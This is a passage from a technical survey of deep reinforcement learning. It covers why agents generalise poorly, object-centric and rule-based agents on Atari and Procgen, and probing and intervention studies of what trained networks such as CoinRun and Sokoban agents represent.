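These gains came on tasks where agents trained and were tested under the same conditions. Procgen, the suite from Cobbe and colleagues, tests agents on levels they have not seen. Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that one cause of failure on Procgen is using the same image features to choose actions and to estimate the return, as PPO agents usually do.

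Their example comes from Ninja, a Procgen game with a reward of 10 at the end of each level. Two levels begin with the same arrangement of platforms and bombs but have different backgrounds. The agent finishes one in 24 steps and the other in 50. With γ = 0.99, the values at the start would be

$$10 \times 0.99^{24} \approx 7.9 \quad\text{and}\quad 10 \times 0.99^{50} \approx 6.1$$

The best action in both levels is to go right. But to estimate the values correctly, the network has to distinguish the levels, and the easiest way to do that is by their backgrounds. The policy then uses features that depend on the background, which may lead to poor actions in a new level.

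Simply using two networks doesn't work, because policy updates are too noisy for a network to learn good image features from them. Raileanu and Fergus therefore also trained the policy network to predict the advantage of an action, Q(s, a) − V(s), which is how much better the action is than the agent's usual behaviour. The advantage of moving right depends much less on the length of the level than the value does. They also trained the policy's features so that another network could not predict from them which of two screens came earlier in an episode, which removes clues about how much of the level remains.

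The IDAAC agent trained on 200 levels of each Procgen game and set a new record on unseen levels. Because IDAAC used the standard training levels, narrow data cannot fully explain earlier agents' lower scores. Their training method had also encouraged them to use features irrelevant to choosing an action.

### Exploring what the agent doesn't know

In the grid experiment by Jiang and colleagues, better exploration was enough for an agent to succeed from a new starting position. They applied the same idea to Procgen with an agent called EDE, which has several value predictors that share one set of image features. Each predictor estimates a range of possible returns for every action.

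Suppose that all the predictors expect an action to return either 0 or 10, with equal probability. They agree, so trying the action again would probably teach the agent little. If some expect 0 and others expect 10, at least some of them are wrong, and another attempt would help to settle it. EDE explores where the predictors disagree. It chooses the action with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + \varphi\,\sigma(s,a)$$

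where σ measures disagreement between the predictors and φ sets how strongly the agent explores.

Separating disagreement from chance matters more in Procgen than in a single game, because an agent often can't tell which level it is in, so its return stays uncertain however much it practises. Two methods that explored according to total uncertainty did worse than ordinary DQN on Procgen, although both are competitive on Atari.

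EDE is based on QR-DQN, a version of DQN that predicts a range of returns. On the full distribution of Procgen levels, EDE's median score across games was almost three times that of QR-DQN, and its interquartile mean was more than twice as high. EDE also beat IDAAC on both measures and roughly matched it on the mean. In Crafter, a survival game that generates a new world for every episode, Jiang and colleagues raised the score of an agent called Rainbow from 4.3% to 11.7% by changing only its exploration method. Crafter has no separate set of test worlds, so this result measures learning across many worlds rather than a generalisation gap.

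EDE's exploration rule gives the agent no information about which features matter, so EDE's gains support the view that agents generalise poorly partly because they haven't gathered the right experience. These gains also fit the narrow-data explanation, except that here the training levels offered the missing experience and the agent had failed to collect it.

### Unfamiliar backgrounds

Data augmentation alters training images in ways that shouldn't affect the right action, such as shifting them by a few pixels or overlaying another picture. Within a single game, this helps an agent learn more from a small amount of experience. Long and colleagues note that random shifts and crops raised the median score of an efficient version of DQN from 0.06 to 0.28 on Atari 100k.

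Augmentation can also prepare agents for images they see only after training. *VIGOR* (Park, Myung and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to control simulated robots from clean camera images, then tested them zero-shot on seven kinds of visual change, including new backgrounds, lighting and camera positions. The table gives the average return in those tests for six of the ten agents.

| Agent | Control tasks | Manipulation tasks |
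|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | 599 | 40 |
| DrQ-v2 | 626 | 41 |
| DreamerV3 | 635 | 64 |
| SRM | 752 | 92 |
| DreamerV3 with VIGOR | 768 | 98 |
| TD-MPC2 with VIGOR | 778 | 132 |

TD-MPC2 learned faster than the other existing agents but had the lowest scores under visual changes. It plans by predicting several hidden states in a row. Park and colleagues argue that an unfamiliar background produces an unusual hidden state, and that the error then grows because each prediction builds on the last.

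VIGOR addresses this during training. Half of each batch of images gets a small random shift, and the other half gets a shift and an overlaid picture. The world model must predict the next hidden state as though the overlay were absent:

$$\text{loss} = \lVert d(z_{\text{altered}}, a) - z_{\text{next}} \rVert^2$$

Here *d* is the world model's prediction, and the target comes from the next image, shifted only slightly. VIGOR also trains the encoder to give similar hidden states to the two versions of an image. In an experiment on two tasks from each group, removing both objectives reduced the manipulation score to 33% of VIGOR's. Strongly altering all the images instead of half of them reduced the score on control tasks to 48%, apparently because it disrupted learning.

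Park and colleagues found that rotated camera views remained difficult, and they did not test changes to the physics or the task. VIGOR addresses failures like the one in Breakout when the paddle and ball turned red, but its results give no reason to expect that an agent would cope when the ice floes in Frostbite stop moving.

### Learning what to ignore

Augmentation and IDAAC contain no objects or concepts, but they do teach a network what to ignore. If *s* is the original image and *s̃* the same image with a different background, VIGOR pushes the network towards

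$$\varphi(\tilde{s}) \approx \varphi(s)$$

Augmentation trains the agent to ignore changes that don't matter, which is state abstraction. Its success supports the view that weak state abstraction causes some out-of-distribution failures. But the researchers decide which changes don't matter, so augmentation also gives the agent knowledge.

Latent prediction, in which an agent predicts its own later hidden states, is a less clear case. A hidden state that predicts rewards and later hidden states comes close to satisfying bisimulation, the strictest rule for merging states. Such a state can leave out irrelevant details, but the prediction objective doesn't require it to. For example, the network may keep a background that moves predictably.

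Ye and colleagues trained a second network to redraw the screen from EfficientZero's hidden states. This network could redraw the current screen well whether or not EfficientZero had trained on latent prediction. It could roughly redraw later screens from predicted states only when EfficientZero had trained on latent prediction. The main benefit of latent prediction therefore seems to have been a more accurate model, not a more selective one. TD-MPC2 also learns by latent prediction, yet it did worst when the background changed, which fits this interpretation.

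### Do the shortcomings share a cause?

If weak abstraction were the only important cause of all three shortcomings, an agent that overcame one should also make progress on the others. TD-MPC2 is a counterexample, because it had the best sample efficiency among the existing agents but the worst results under visual changes. Adding VIGOR more than tripled its score on the altered manipulation tasks but left its sample efficiency about the same. Jiang and colleagues describe a similar pattern in agents that learn action values, which compete well on single environments but do particularly badly across generated levels.

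The evidence on transfer is less direct. Atari 100k doesn't measure transfer, so BBF could have human-level scores in many games and still learn nothing that would help it with another game. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) reports that UniZero, an agent that plans with a learned world model, performed much worse when one network had to learn several Atari games. A network that had formed concepts common to those games might have benefited from training on them together. However, updates for one game can disrupt what a network has learned about another, so the drop in performance could come from an optimisation problem rather than weak abstraction.

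These results weaken the claim that one cause explains everything, but they are compatible with Mitchell's earlier, more cautious view that weak abstraction is partly responsible. Sample efficiency may depend on both optimisation and abstraction, while transfer may depend more on abstraction. If so, resets would make an agent learn faster without helping it in a new game.

A more direct test would be to train BBF on one Atari game with and without resets, stop each version at the same score, and then measure how quickly each learns a second game. If the version with resets learned the first game faster but had no advantage in the second, resets would have improved sample efficiency but not transfer. Repeating the experiment with augmentation would show whether learning what to ignore in one game helps an agent learn another.

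## Experiments that build abstraction into the agent

The most direct way to test whether weak abstraction is the cause is to give agents good abstractions and see whether all three shortcomings lessen. Researchers have tried this with objects, relations, logical rules, groups of equivalent states and reusable skills. An abstraction usually includes knowledge, as EMPA's rule language did, so the most informative experiments give the same knowledge to an ordinary agent or remove the components one at a time.

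### From pixels to objects to actions

An ordinary network turns the screen into one long list of numbers, with no separate place for the ball or the paddle. An object-centric agent works in stages:

1. It finds the objects. Some experiments read them from the game's memory, and others use a vision network that has already trained on other images. A third method, slot attention, learns to find objects without labels. It has a fixed number of vectors, called slots, and each patch of the image divides its weight among them, so that each slot tends to end up describing one object.
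2. It describes each object with its own vector, which may contain position, speed, size and colour.
3. It relates the objects, either with fixed formulas such as the distance between two of them or with a network that processes every pair in the same way.
4. It chooses an action from the objects and relations, or predicts how each object will move and plans with the predictions.

*Learning Interactive World Model for Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an equation for how objects affect one another. Without its noise terms, it is

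$$d^{\,i}_{t+1} = f_{\text{self}}(d^{\,i}_t, c^{\,i}, a_t) + \sum_{j \in N_t(i)} f_{\text{inter}}(d^{\,i}_t, d^{\,j}_t, c^{\,j})$$

Here *d* is an object's changing properties, such as position, *c* is its constant ones, such as mass, and *a* is the agent's action. N is the set of objects interacting with object *i* at that moment. The sum is empty while a ball is in flight and has one term when the ball reaches a paddle. Because every pair shares the function f_inter, what the model learns from a ball and a paddle can carry over to a ball and a wall. This resembles variable binding, since *i* and *j* can be any objects, although the learned function may still predict poorly for unfamiliar ones.

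### Schema Networks on altered Breakout

*Schema Networks* (Kansky, Silver and colleagues, 2017) reports an early test with a good control. The agent learns rules, called schemas, that list the conditions for an effect. A schema for Breakout might be that a ball moving down will move up next if part of the paddle is just below it. The conditions describe positions relative to the affected object, so the rule holds anywhere on the screen. The learning algorithm adds one rule at a time, and accepts only rules that make no false predictions on the data and explain something the earlier rules missed. To act, the agent picks a reward it could reach and works backwards to the actions that would produce it.

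The researchers gave the agent a labelled list of objects, so it did not have to find them itself. They gave A3C, a policy-gradient agent, the same information as 34 extra image channels marking the shapes and the parts of the paddle. They then tested all the agents on altered games without further training.

| Altered game | A3C, image only | A3C, image and objects | Schema Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
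| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.60 | 11.10 | 41.42 |
| Wall in the middle | 9.55 | 8.00 | 35.22 |
| Bricks that reappear elsewhere | 6.83 | 6.88 | 21.38 |
| Three balls and no bricks | −39.35 | −17.52 | −0.11 |

Giving A3C the objects helped it little. Its scores improved in two of the four games, and with the raised paddle the gain was smaller than the standard deviation of the scores. So most of the advantage came from how Schema Networks used the objects. Schema Networks also plan, which A3C does not, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of planning from that of the relative rules. A planner that learned from pixels would have been a fairer comparison. A3C also trained on only 200,000 frames, a thousandth of the usual number for Atari, although this version of Breakout was simplified.

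Schema Networks improved on all three shortcomings at once, as the common-cause claim predicts. They learned a small version of Breakout faster than A3C did. After training on the standard game, they needed no further training for the version with a wall, while a network designed for transfer needed a lot more. But the physics was deterministic and the same in every variation, and the object list contained no errors.

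A year later, Zambaldi and colleagues designed a network to relate objects without specifying the objects in advance. In *Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), they treated each cell of the image network's output as a possible object and used attention, a mechanism that lets each cell draw information from the others. One of their tests was a puzzle in which keys open boxes that contain further keys. After training on short chains of boxes, the agent could solve longer chains, which combined familiar steps in new ways, while a similar agent without the relational layers mostly failed.

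### Policies made of concepts and rules

Three later agents, all from overlapping groups of researchers, choose actions with named concepts.

| Agent | Supplied from outside | Learned by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| SCoBots | Objects, formulas for relations, sometimes a choice of which objects matter | How to act on the relations |
| NUDGE | Objects and the conditions that rules may mention | Which rules to use and how much weight each gets |
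| BlendRL | Objects, plus conditions and rules written by a language model | Rule weights, a neural policy, and when to rely on each |

SCoBots, the agents that exposed the shortcut in Pong, get a nearly perfect object list from the console's memory and use fixed formulas to compute distance, speed and similar quantities. A small neural network learns to act on the results, and an algorithm then converts the network into a decision tree. Delfosse and colleagues found that SCoBots scored at least as well as ordinary PPO agents in all nine games they tested, and slightly better in five.

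However, SCoBots also fell to the level of random play when the opponent in Pong became invisible, even though their inputs included the exact position of the ball and its distance from the paddle. One version coped because a person had used knowledge of the game to remove the opponent from its inputs, not because the agent was better at abstracting.

Without the formulas, the decision trees did worse in six of the nine games, but the neural version did significantly worse only in Seaquest. A neural network can subtract two coordinates without being given a formula. This test used the original games, so the formulas may still help when a game changes.

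*Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction* (Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues, 2023) introduces NUDGE, which writes its policy as logical rules. For example, a rule can make the agent go right if it has no key and there is a key to its right. The search starts with very simple rules and adds conditions one by one. It keeps the rules whose choices agree best with those of a neural agent that already plays well, and reinforcement learning then adjusts their weights. Using the neural agent as a guide avoids searching through an enormous number of possible rules, but the rules could also copy its shortcuts. If the neural agent based its moves in Pong on the opponent, rules about the opponent would score well in the search.

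BlendRL gets its rules from GPT-4o, a language model, which saves an expert from writing them. Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *BlendRL*, combine a rule-based policy with an ordinary neural one:

$$\pi = \beta\,\pi_{\text{neural}} + (1-\beta)\,\pi_{\text{logic}}$$

The weight β changes with the situation. In Kangaroo, it rises when a monkey or a coconut is close, so the neural policy handles the dodging and punching. When nothing is nearby, rules such as "go up if on a ladder" take over. BlendRL reached 474% of the human reference in Kangaroo, compared with 26% for PPO and 98% for DQN. It also beat both agents in Seaquest and Donkey Kong.

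The researchers then removed the enemies from Kangaroo and Seaquest and the barrels from Donkey Kong. PPO scored zero in all three games. BlendRL averaged 187, 113 and 263 points, with large differences between runs. Its original Kangaroo score of 474% is about 14,000 points by the usual reference scores, so 187 is a very small fraction of it. Part of that fall was unavoidable because there were no monkeys left to punch for points. Still, BlendRL could make progress towards the goal where PPO could not.

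This is hard to credit to the logical form of the rules, because GPT-4o supplied knowledge of what ladders are for, whereas PPO had to learn it from a reward that favours punching monkeys. A fairer test would give PPO the same knowledge in another form, such as a small bonus for climbing. Delfosse and colleagues did something similar with SCoBots. Adding a reward for getting closer to the joey was enough for the SCoBots to complete the level. Without it, they collected points and never finished.

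### Grouping equivalent states

Another approach leaves out objects and trains the network to group states by bisimulation, the rule that merges states with the same rewards and the same transitions between groups. The best-known agent of this kind is Deep Bisimulation for Control, which Amy Zhang and colleagues presented in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (2020). It trains an encoder so that the distance between the codes *z* of two states matches the difference in what happens next:

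$$\lVert z_i - z_j \rVert_1 \approx |r_i - r_j| + \gamma\, W_2\big(P(\cdot \mid z_i, a_i),\, P(\cdot \mid z_j, a_j)\big)$$

The W term measures how far apart the predicted next states are. Suppose a simulated robot stands in the same pose in front of two different videos. The reward and the next pose are the same for both, so the right-hand side is close to zero and the encoder learns to give the two images nearly the same code. This agent learned better with videos playing behind the robot than agents trained to reconstruct the whole image, because reconstruction forces a network to encode the video too.

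The method depends heavily on reward. If the agent has seen no reward yet, a network that gives every state the same code satisfies the equation, because both sides are zero. The method would not have fixed the CoinRun agent either, because a code that tracked only the end wall would have predicted the training rewards as well as one that tracked the coin.

### Reusing skills

Cannon and Şimşek (2024), in *Accelerating Task Generalisation with Multi-Level Skill Hierarchies*, built in temporal abstraction. Their method, Fracture Cluster Options, looks for short stretches of behaviour that recur across successful runs:

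1. It cuts the runs into pieces, each consisting of a starting state and the next few actions.
2. It clusters similar pieces, such as different ways of going through a doorway.
3. It scores each cluster by averaging three numbers: the estimated chance that it appears in a successful run, its share of all the pieces, and a measure of how evenly its use is spread over runs.
4. It turns the best clusters into skills that the agent can choose like ordinary actions.
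5. It repeats the process on runs that include those skills, which yields skills made of other skills.

A cluster's estimated probability of appearing is (successful runs containing it + 1) / (successful runs + 2). A cluster found in 18 of 20 successful runs scores 19/22, or 0.86. The added 1 and 2 keep the estimate from being too extreme when there are few runs.

In small grid worlds, new tasks became easier to learn as the hierarchy got deeper. In several Procgen games, the method beat PPO, PPO with a single layer of skills, and Phasic Policy Gradient (a stronger relative of PPO) on tasks both inside and outside the training distribution. This is the clearest evidence in this section that built-in abstraction helps transfer, because the agent learns the skills from its own experience instead of getting them from a programmer. However, the actions and physics stayed the same throughout,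 and the agent could keep learning in the new tasks.

### When the agent has to find the objects

Most real tasks don't give the agent a list of objects. *Relational Object-Centric Actor-Critic* (2023) notes that learned object representations work well mainly in fairly simple scenes with clearly distinct objects. Researchers have therefore turned to vision networks already trained on other images. ObjectZero, in *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026), plans with objects from a pretrained encoder whose weights stay fixed. *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2024) instead rebuilt SCoBots with an object finder that learns without labels.

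Zhang, Jelley and colleagues (2025), in *Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, started from a fault in world models that learn by reconstructing the screen. The training objective mostly measures how accurately these models reproduce the background. In the action game Hollow Knight, an agent called STORM reconstructed the scenery accurately but left out the boss it was supposed to fight.

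OC-STORM adds information about objects to the STORM agent. A person marks the important objects in about 6 to 12 frames, and a pretrained network then tracks them through the game and produces a vector for each. The world model receives these vectors along with a small version of the screen, and the policy trains inside the model. Over 100,000 samples, or about three hours of play, OC-STORM learned faster than STORM on most Hollow Knight bosses and usually ended up stronger, particularly against the harder ones. There were three runs per boss.

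On Atari 100k the benefit depended on whether the vision network could find everything that mattered.

| Games | STORM | OC-STORM |
|---|---|---|
| All 26, mean | 114.2% | 134.8% |
| All 26, median | 42.5% | 43.8% |
| 13 where it finds all key objects, mean | 147.7% | 186.2% |
| 13 where it misses some, mean | 80.8% | 83.4% |

The median hardly changed, and it is less than half that of BBF or EfficientZero, neither of which uses object representations. Changes to optimisation and prediction have so far improved sample efficiency in Atari more than object representations have. However, Atari screens are simple enough for an ordinary world model to capture almost everything. Object representations may matter more in games such as Hollow Knight, where an ordinary world model can't do this.

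When the researchers gave STORM outlines of the same objects instead of vectors, its mean score was 107.2%, lower than with no objects. They attribute this to the outlines' low resolution, which loses small details, and to noise that makes the outlines hard to predict. OC-STORM still has difficulty with scenes that contain identical objects, which it may confuse, and with walls and open space, which a list of objects represents poorly.

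FIOC-WM, the agent that the interaction equation comes from, also uses a pretrained vision network to help find its objects. A high-level policy picks which two objects should interact next, such as the robot arm and the kettle, and a low-level policy carries out the interaction. The researchers removed parts of the agent and measured its success rate on simulated household tasks. The last column is the difference between the other two.

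| Version | Practised tasks | New combinations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete agent | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| No split between constant and changing properties | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| No model of which objects interact | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| No high-level policy | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| World model trained on random actions | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.16 |

Modelling interactions improved the agent's performance overall, but it raised both success rates by 0.18 and so left the gap between them unchanged. The high-level policy narrowed the gap, but better training data narrowed it by the same amount.

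*When Object-Centric World Models Meet Policy Learning* (Ferraro, Nakano and colleagues, 2025) reports a case where representing a scene as objects made control worse. Its world model, DLPWM, learns from pixels to represent a scene as particles, each with a position, depth, size, transparency and appearance. DLPWM reconstructed robot scenes about as well as DreamerV3 or better, including objects with combinations of shape and colour it had not seen. But when a policy was trained on the particles to lift a cube, the arm learned to reach the cube and then struggled to grasp and lift it. DreamerV3, which does not represent objects separately, did better on this task.

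The researchers examined 39 moments when the arm touched the object. The object's code had begun to change up to ten frames before contact, when the arm was near but the object was not moving. A policy that relies on the code would then get misleading information just when it most needs precision. This is a plausible explanation for the failure, but the researchers offer it as a hypothesis, and each result comes from only two runs. They tried two different networks for relating the particles and got the same failure with both, so the way the policy combined the objects is less likely to be the cause.

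### Perfect objects and unfamiliar combinations

Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026, *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*) tested object-centric representations more systematically, using questions about pictures instead of control tasks. They generated scenes from objects with known properties. In one set of scenes, shape, size and material combined to give 192 possible objects. They kept a fifth of these objects for testing and trained on 80%, 40% or 20% of the total. The test questions were therefore about new combinations of familiar properties.

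They compared an ordinary pretrained encoder, which describes an image with 256 patches, with an object-centric version that uses slot attention to reduce the patches to seven slots. A small or a larger network then answered the questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers about new combinations.

| Combinations in training | Patches, small network | Slots, small network | Patches, larger network | Slots, larger network |
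|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 69.5 | 76.5 | 85.4 | 82.5 |
| 40% | 58.8 | 71.1 | 70.3 | 73.3 |
| 20% | 50.0 | 55.6 | 55.4 | 55.5 |

Slots helped most when the network answering the questions was small, and they also helped when there were fewer training images. With plenty of varied data and a larger network, ordinary patches did as well as slots and sometimes better. So built-in objects partly substitute for data and computing power, which fits the idea that a good abstraction reduces how much experience an agent needs.

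The most telling result comes from a version that received the true properties of every object, so it had no vision problem to solve. It answered nearly all questions about combinations it had seen in training. On new combinations, it was almost perfect after training on 80% of all combinations, but it struggled to reach 80% accuracy after training on only 20%. Having the true properties of the objects was therefore not enough for it to learn a rule that worked for every combination.

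### Good information next to bad

An October 2026 study, *Before We Adapt*, asked why learned world models fail in places that follow the same rules as the training environment. An agent on a grid can turn left, turn right or step forward. The researchers trained two kinds of world model in one of four rooms, froze them and measured how well they predicted the next step in the others. Stepping forward works identically in every room. The measure was

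$$G = \log_{10}\frac{\text{prediction error in the new room}}{\text{average error in the training room}}$$

so a value of 1 means ten times the error. One version of the input gave the agent's coordinates on the whole map and the direction it faced. Another replaced the coordinates with the distances to the nearest obstacle in front, behind, left and right. A third gave both.

The models given map coordinates made larger errors in new rooms, especially those furthest outside the training range, while the error of models given distances stayed much more stable. To rule out differences in layout as the cause, the researchers also moved the training room 26 or 39 squares along the map without changing anything inside it. The coordinate-based models still got worse, while the distance-based ones kept most of their accuracy. Hill and colleagues similarly found that their agent generalised better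 when the view was centred on it.

The models with both inputs performed in between. The extra coordinates did harm even though these models had everything the distance-based models had. TD-MPC, one of the two world models, learns its own internal representation, which could in principle have filtered the coordinates out but did not do so reliably. A simple readout of the agent's direction from that representation, fitted in the training room, did not always work elsewhere.

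The researchers call the distance input an optimistic reference because they chose it to be insensitive to the change they tested. They measured prediction error, not reward, so the study doesn't establish how much worse an agent would act.

### Unnecessary, wrong or unreliable

These mixed results have three possible explanations. Abstraction may not be the main bottleneck, researchers may be building in the wrong abstractions, or the abstractions may be right but learned too unreliably to use. Experiments that supply the objects by hand help to distinguish these explanations, because they remove errors in finding the objects.

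| Change, with everything else held fixed | What a large improvement suggests |
|---|---|
| Exact objects in place of learned ones | The agent was learning its objects unreliably |
| Exact objects throughout, but different relations or fewer misleading inputs | The earlier abstraction was the wrong one |
| Exact objects throughout, but more varied training or better optimisation | Finding and encoding objects was not the main obstacle |

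Unreliable learning explains some failures. OC-STORM gained a lot only where its vision network found all the key objects. But agents can tolerate some error. Delfosse and colleagues trained the neural version of SCoBots with a 5% chance of missing an object and random position errors of a few pixels, and its scores fell noticeably only in Kangaroo. DLPWM still lacks the decisive comparison, which is to train the same policy on the exact positions of the arm and cube from the simulator. If the policy then learned to lift the cube, the drifting codes would be the likely cause of the original failure, but not if it still failed.

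The evidence that agents generalise poorly because they have the wrong abstractions is stronger. A3C gained little from a list of objects, and SCoBots given exact objects still followed the opponent. On HackAtari, agents that saw only object masks coped with changes of colour but failed when the ice floes stopped moving. In the four rooms, by contrast, replacing coordinates with distances helped without any change to the learning algorithm. An abstraction seems to help when it leaves out the thing that will change. Someone has to know or discover what that is, and in most of these experiments a person supplied the answer.

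The remaining view is that abstraction is not the bottleneck. Its best support is the network that was given every object's true properties and still needed to see most of the combinations. More varied training fixed the problem, and better object descriptions could not have, since the descriptions were already perfect. But Shanahan and Mitchell could cite the same result as support for their own view. A learner that treated shape and material as separate slots would not need to see 80% of the combinations before it could handle the rest. An object list saves the network from having to find objects in an image, but the network still has to form the general rule about them, and Shanahan and Mitchell believe it lacks that ability.

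## Inspection of what trained networks represent

A network can receive every object's true properties and still fail to learn a general rule about them. A test score shows the failure but not what the network learned instead. To find out, researchers examine its activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing an observation. This avoids the circular reasoning of inferring a network's concepts from the performance they are supposed to explain.

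### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small, simple model that researchers train to predict a concept from a network's activations, while the network itself stays fixed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) traces the method to language research, where probes looked for grammatical structure. For a yes-or-no concept such as "there is a coin on the screen", the probe is usually

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

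Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* and *b* are numbers the probe learns, and σ converts the result into a probability. If the probe is accurate on new observations, the activations contain the information in a form that is easy to read out.

An accurate probe may have learned to compute a feature itself instead of reading it from the network, so researchers also train a probe on the raw input or on a network with random weights. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) discusses a board-game network where probes could reconstruct the position from the trained network but not from a random one. Training had therefore made the position readable from the network.

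A network may not use the information that a probe finds in it. In Pong, for example, a probe for the ball's height would look accurate even in a network that tracked only the opponent's paddle, because the paddle moves with the ball. A network may also contain information that has no effect on its output. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives the same warning about language models.

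To test whether a network uses a concept, researchers intervene by changing the activations and checking whether behaviour follows. The simplest method adds the probe's weights to the activations:

$$h' = h + w$$

Suppose a network has two activations, h = (1, −1), and the probe's weights are w = (2, 1). Leaving out *b*, the probe's score is 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1. The intervention changes the activations to (3, 0), which raises the score to 6, so the probe indicates the concept much more strongly. If the agent then acts as though the coin were there, its behaviour depends on those activations.

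Interventions can also mislead. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) points out that changing a network's activations may push it into a state unlike any it normally reaches, so that its later computations stop making sense.

### Features in CoinRun

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined a PPO agent trained on CoinRun for about 2 billion steps. They grouped the activations of one layer into a few features, without choosing concepts in advance. They then looked at what each feature responded to and calculated how much it raised or lowered the agent's estimate of success. Several features matched objects in the game, such as coins, enemies and buzzsaws.

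They then edited the network's weights to make the agent blind to particular hazards and tested each version on 10,000 levels. The table gives the percentage of levels that the agent failed because of each hazard.

| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Edited to ignore buzzsaws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Edited to ignore enemies moving left | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 |

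The edits mostly affected the intended hazard. (Enemies can turn round, which may explain the increase in the last column.) But the original agent hit invisible buzzsaws in 32.20% of levels, far more often than the edited agent hit visible ones, so the network evidently had other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

A label such as "coin" can also be more general than the feature it describes. The agent's estimate of success once rose from 95% to 98% because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background happened to be next to a wall, which activated the "coin" feature. The coin was always at the end of the level in training, so the network did not have to represent it separately from its surroundings.

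Hilton and colleagues could interpret features only in the layer that dealt with objects, and the arrangement of objects was what varied between CoinRun levels. This led them to propose the diversity hypothesis, which predicts that a network will usually develop interpretable features for some aspect of its environment, such as the layout of objects, if that aspect varies enough in training, and usually won't otherwise. They reason that people can usually interpret only fairly general features, and that nothing in training pushes a network to learn these if it can memorise its training levels.

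To test this, they chose seven different numbers of training levels and trained two agents for each. Two researchers then judged what share of each agent's features consistently picked out the same objects and affected the agent's estimate of success in a sensible way. The table shows averages of the published figures.

| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
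|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

An agent trained on 100 levels seemed to have memorised how long each level took, using irrelevant background objects. When the agent was trained on many more levels, its features mostly tracked things that mattered for the task. This fits the view that varied training leads a network to form concepts.

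But the measurements are rough. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. They could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on, and they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven".

The experiment also doesn't show that interpretable features cause better generalisation, because the number of training levels could affect both. When that number increased from 100 to 1,000, performance on unseen levels rose by 11 points, but the share of interpretable features did not rise. Either the agents' early gains came from something other than recognisable object features, or the ratings were too crude to detect the change.

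### Plans in a Sokoban network

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Guez and colleagues at DeepMind found that a network called DRC plays it well despite being model-free, meaning it has no built-in model of what its actions will do. DRC has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. It solves more levels if it gets extra time before moving, which suggests that it plans.

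Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a plan in the agent's activations. They trained probes to predict, for every square, the direction, if any, from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction, if any, in which it would next push a box off it. Each probe received only the activations for its own square, yet it did far better than a probe that received the square's raw contents. Across the whole board, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers held the agent still for five steps, the predicted routes became more accurate.

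The researchers then tried to change the agent's plan. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and used the probes' weights to mark the short route as "never" and the start of the long route with the appropriate direction. Depending on the layer, the agent walked the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, compared with 28% to 34% when they added random vectors of similar size. It pushed a box the long way less often, in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% for random vectors.

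*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports a stricter test on difficult levels from the standard collection. The test measured how well each probe predicted the future and how often an intervention based on that probe changed the agent's action as intended. F1 measures accuracy, counting both misses and false alarms, and a perfect score is 100. The best case counts an intervention as successful if it works for any of the alternative moves.

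| Concept | Prediction (F1) | Interventions that worked, average | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probe for the next box was slightly more accurate than the probe for the agent's direction, but interventions with either one rarely worked. Both concepts would have looked important if judged by probe accuracy alone.

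A network may still use a concept even if an intervention on it fails. Bush and colleagues redirected the agent nearly every time using a similar concept, but they used simpler levels and changed many squares at once. Taufeeque and colleagues changed only the current square, which left contradictory information elsewhere on the board.

### How the network builds a plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced the plan to individual parts of the network. Each of its three layers has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number for every square of the board. In some channels, a high number means that a box on that square will be pushed right, and other channels do the same for the remaining directions or for the agent's own moves. The network builds a plan from these channels in four steps:

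1. It marks a few squares beside each box and target.
2. It extends these marks one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. It prefers straight lines but can turn.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it.
4. If two directions compete on the same square, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

When the researchers erased what the network had stored from earlier steps in the 59 channels that hold routes, the share of levels it solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 of the route channels reduced it by 41.3%. The researchers found the same main components in four more networks that started training from different random weights.

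This is much stronger evidence than an accurate probe, because it identifies a mechanism and shows that performance depends on it. However, the explanation doesn't cover how the network switches between boxes, and moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the chosen plan for no apparent reason.

### Larger and unusual boards

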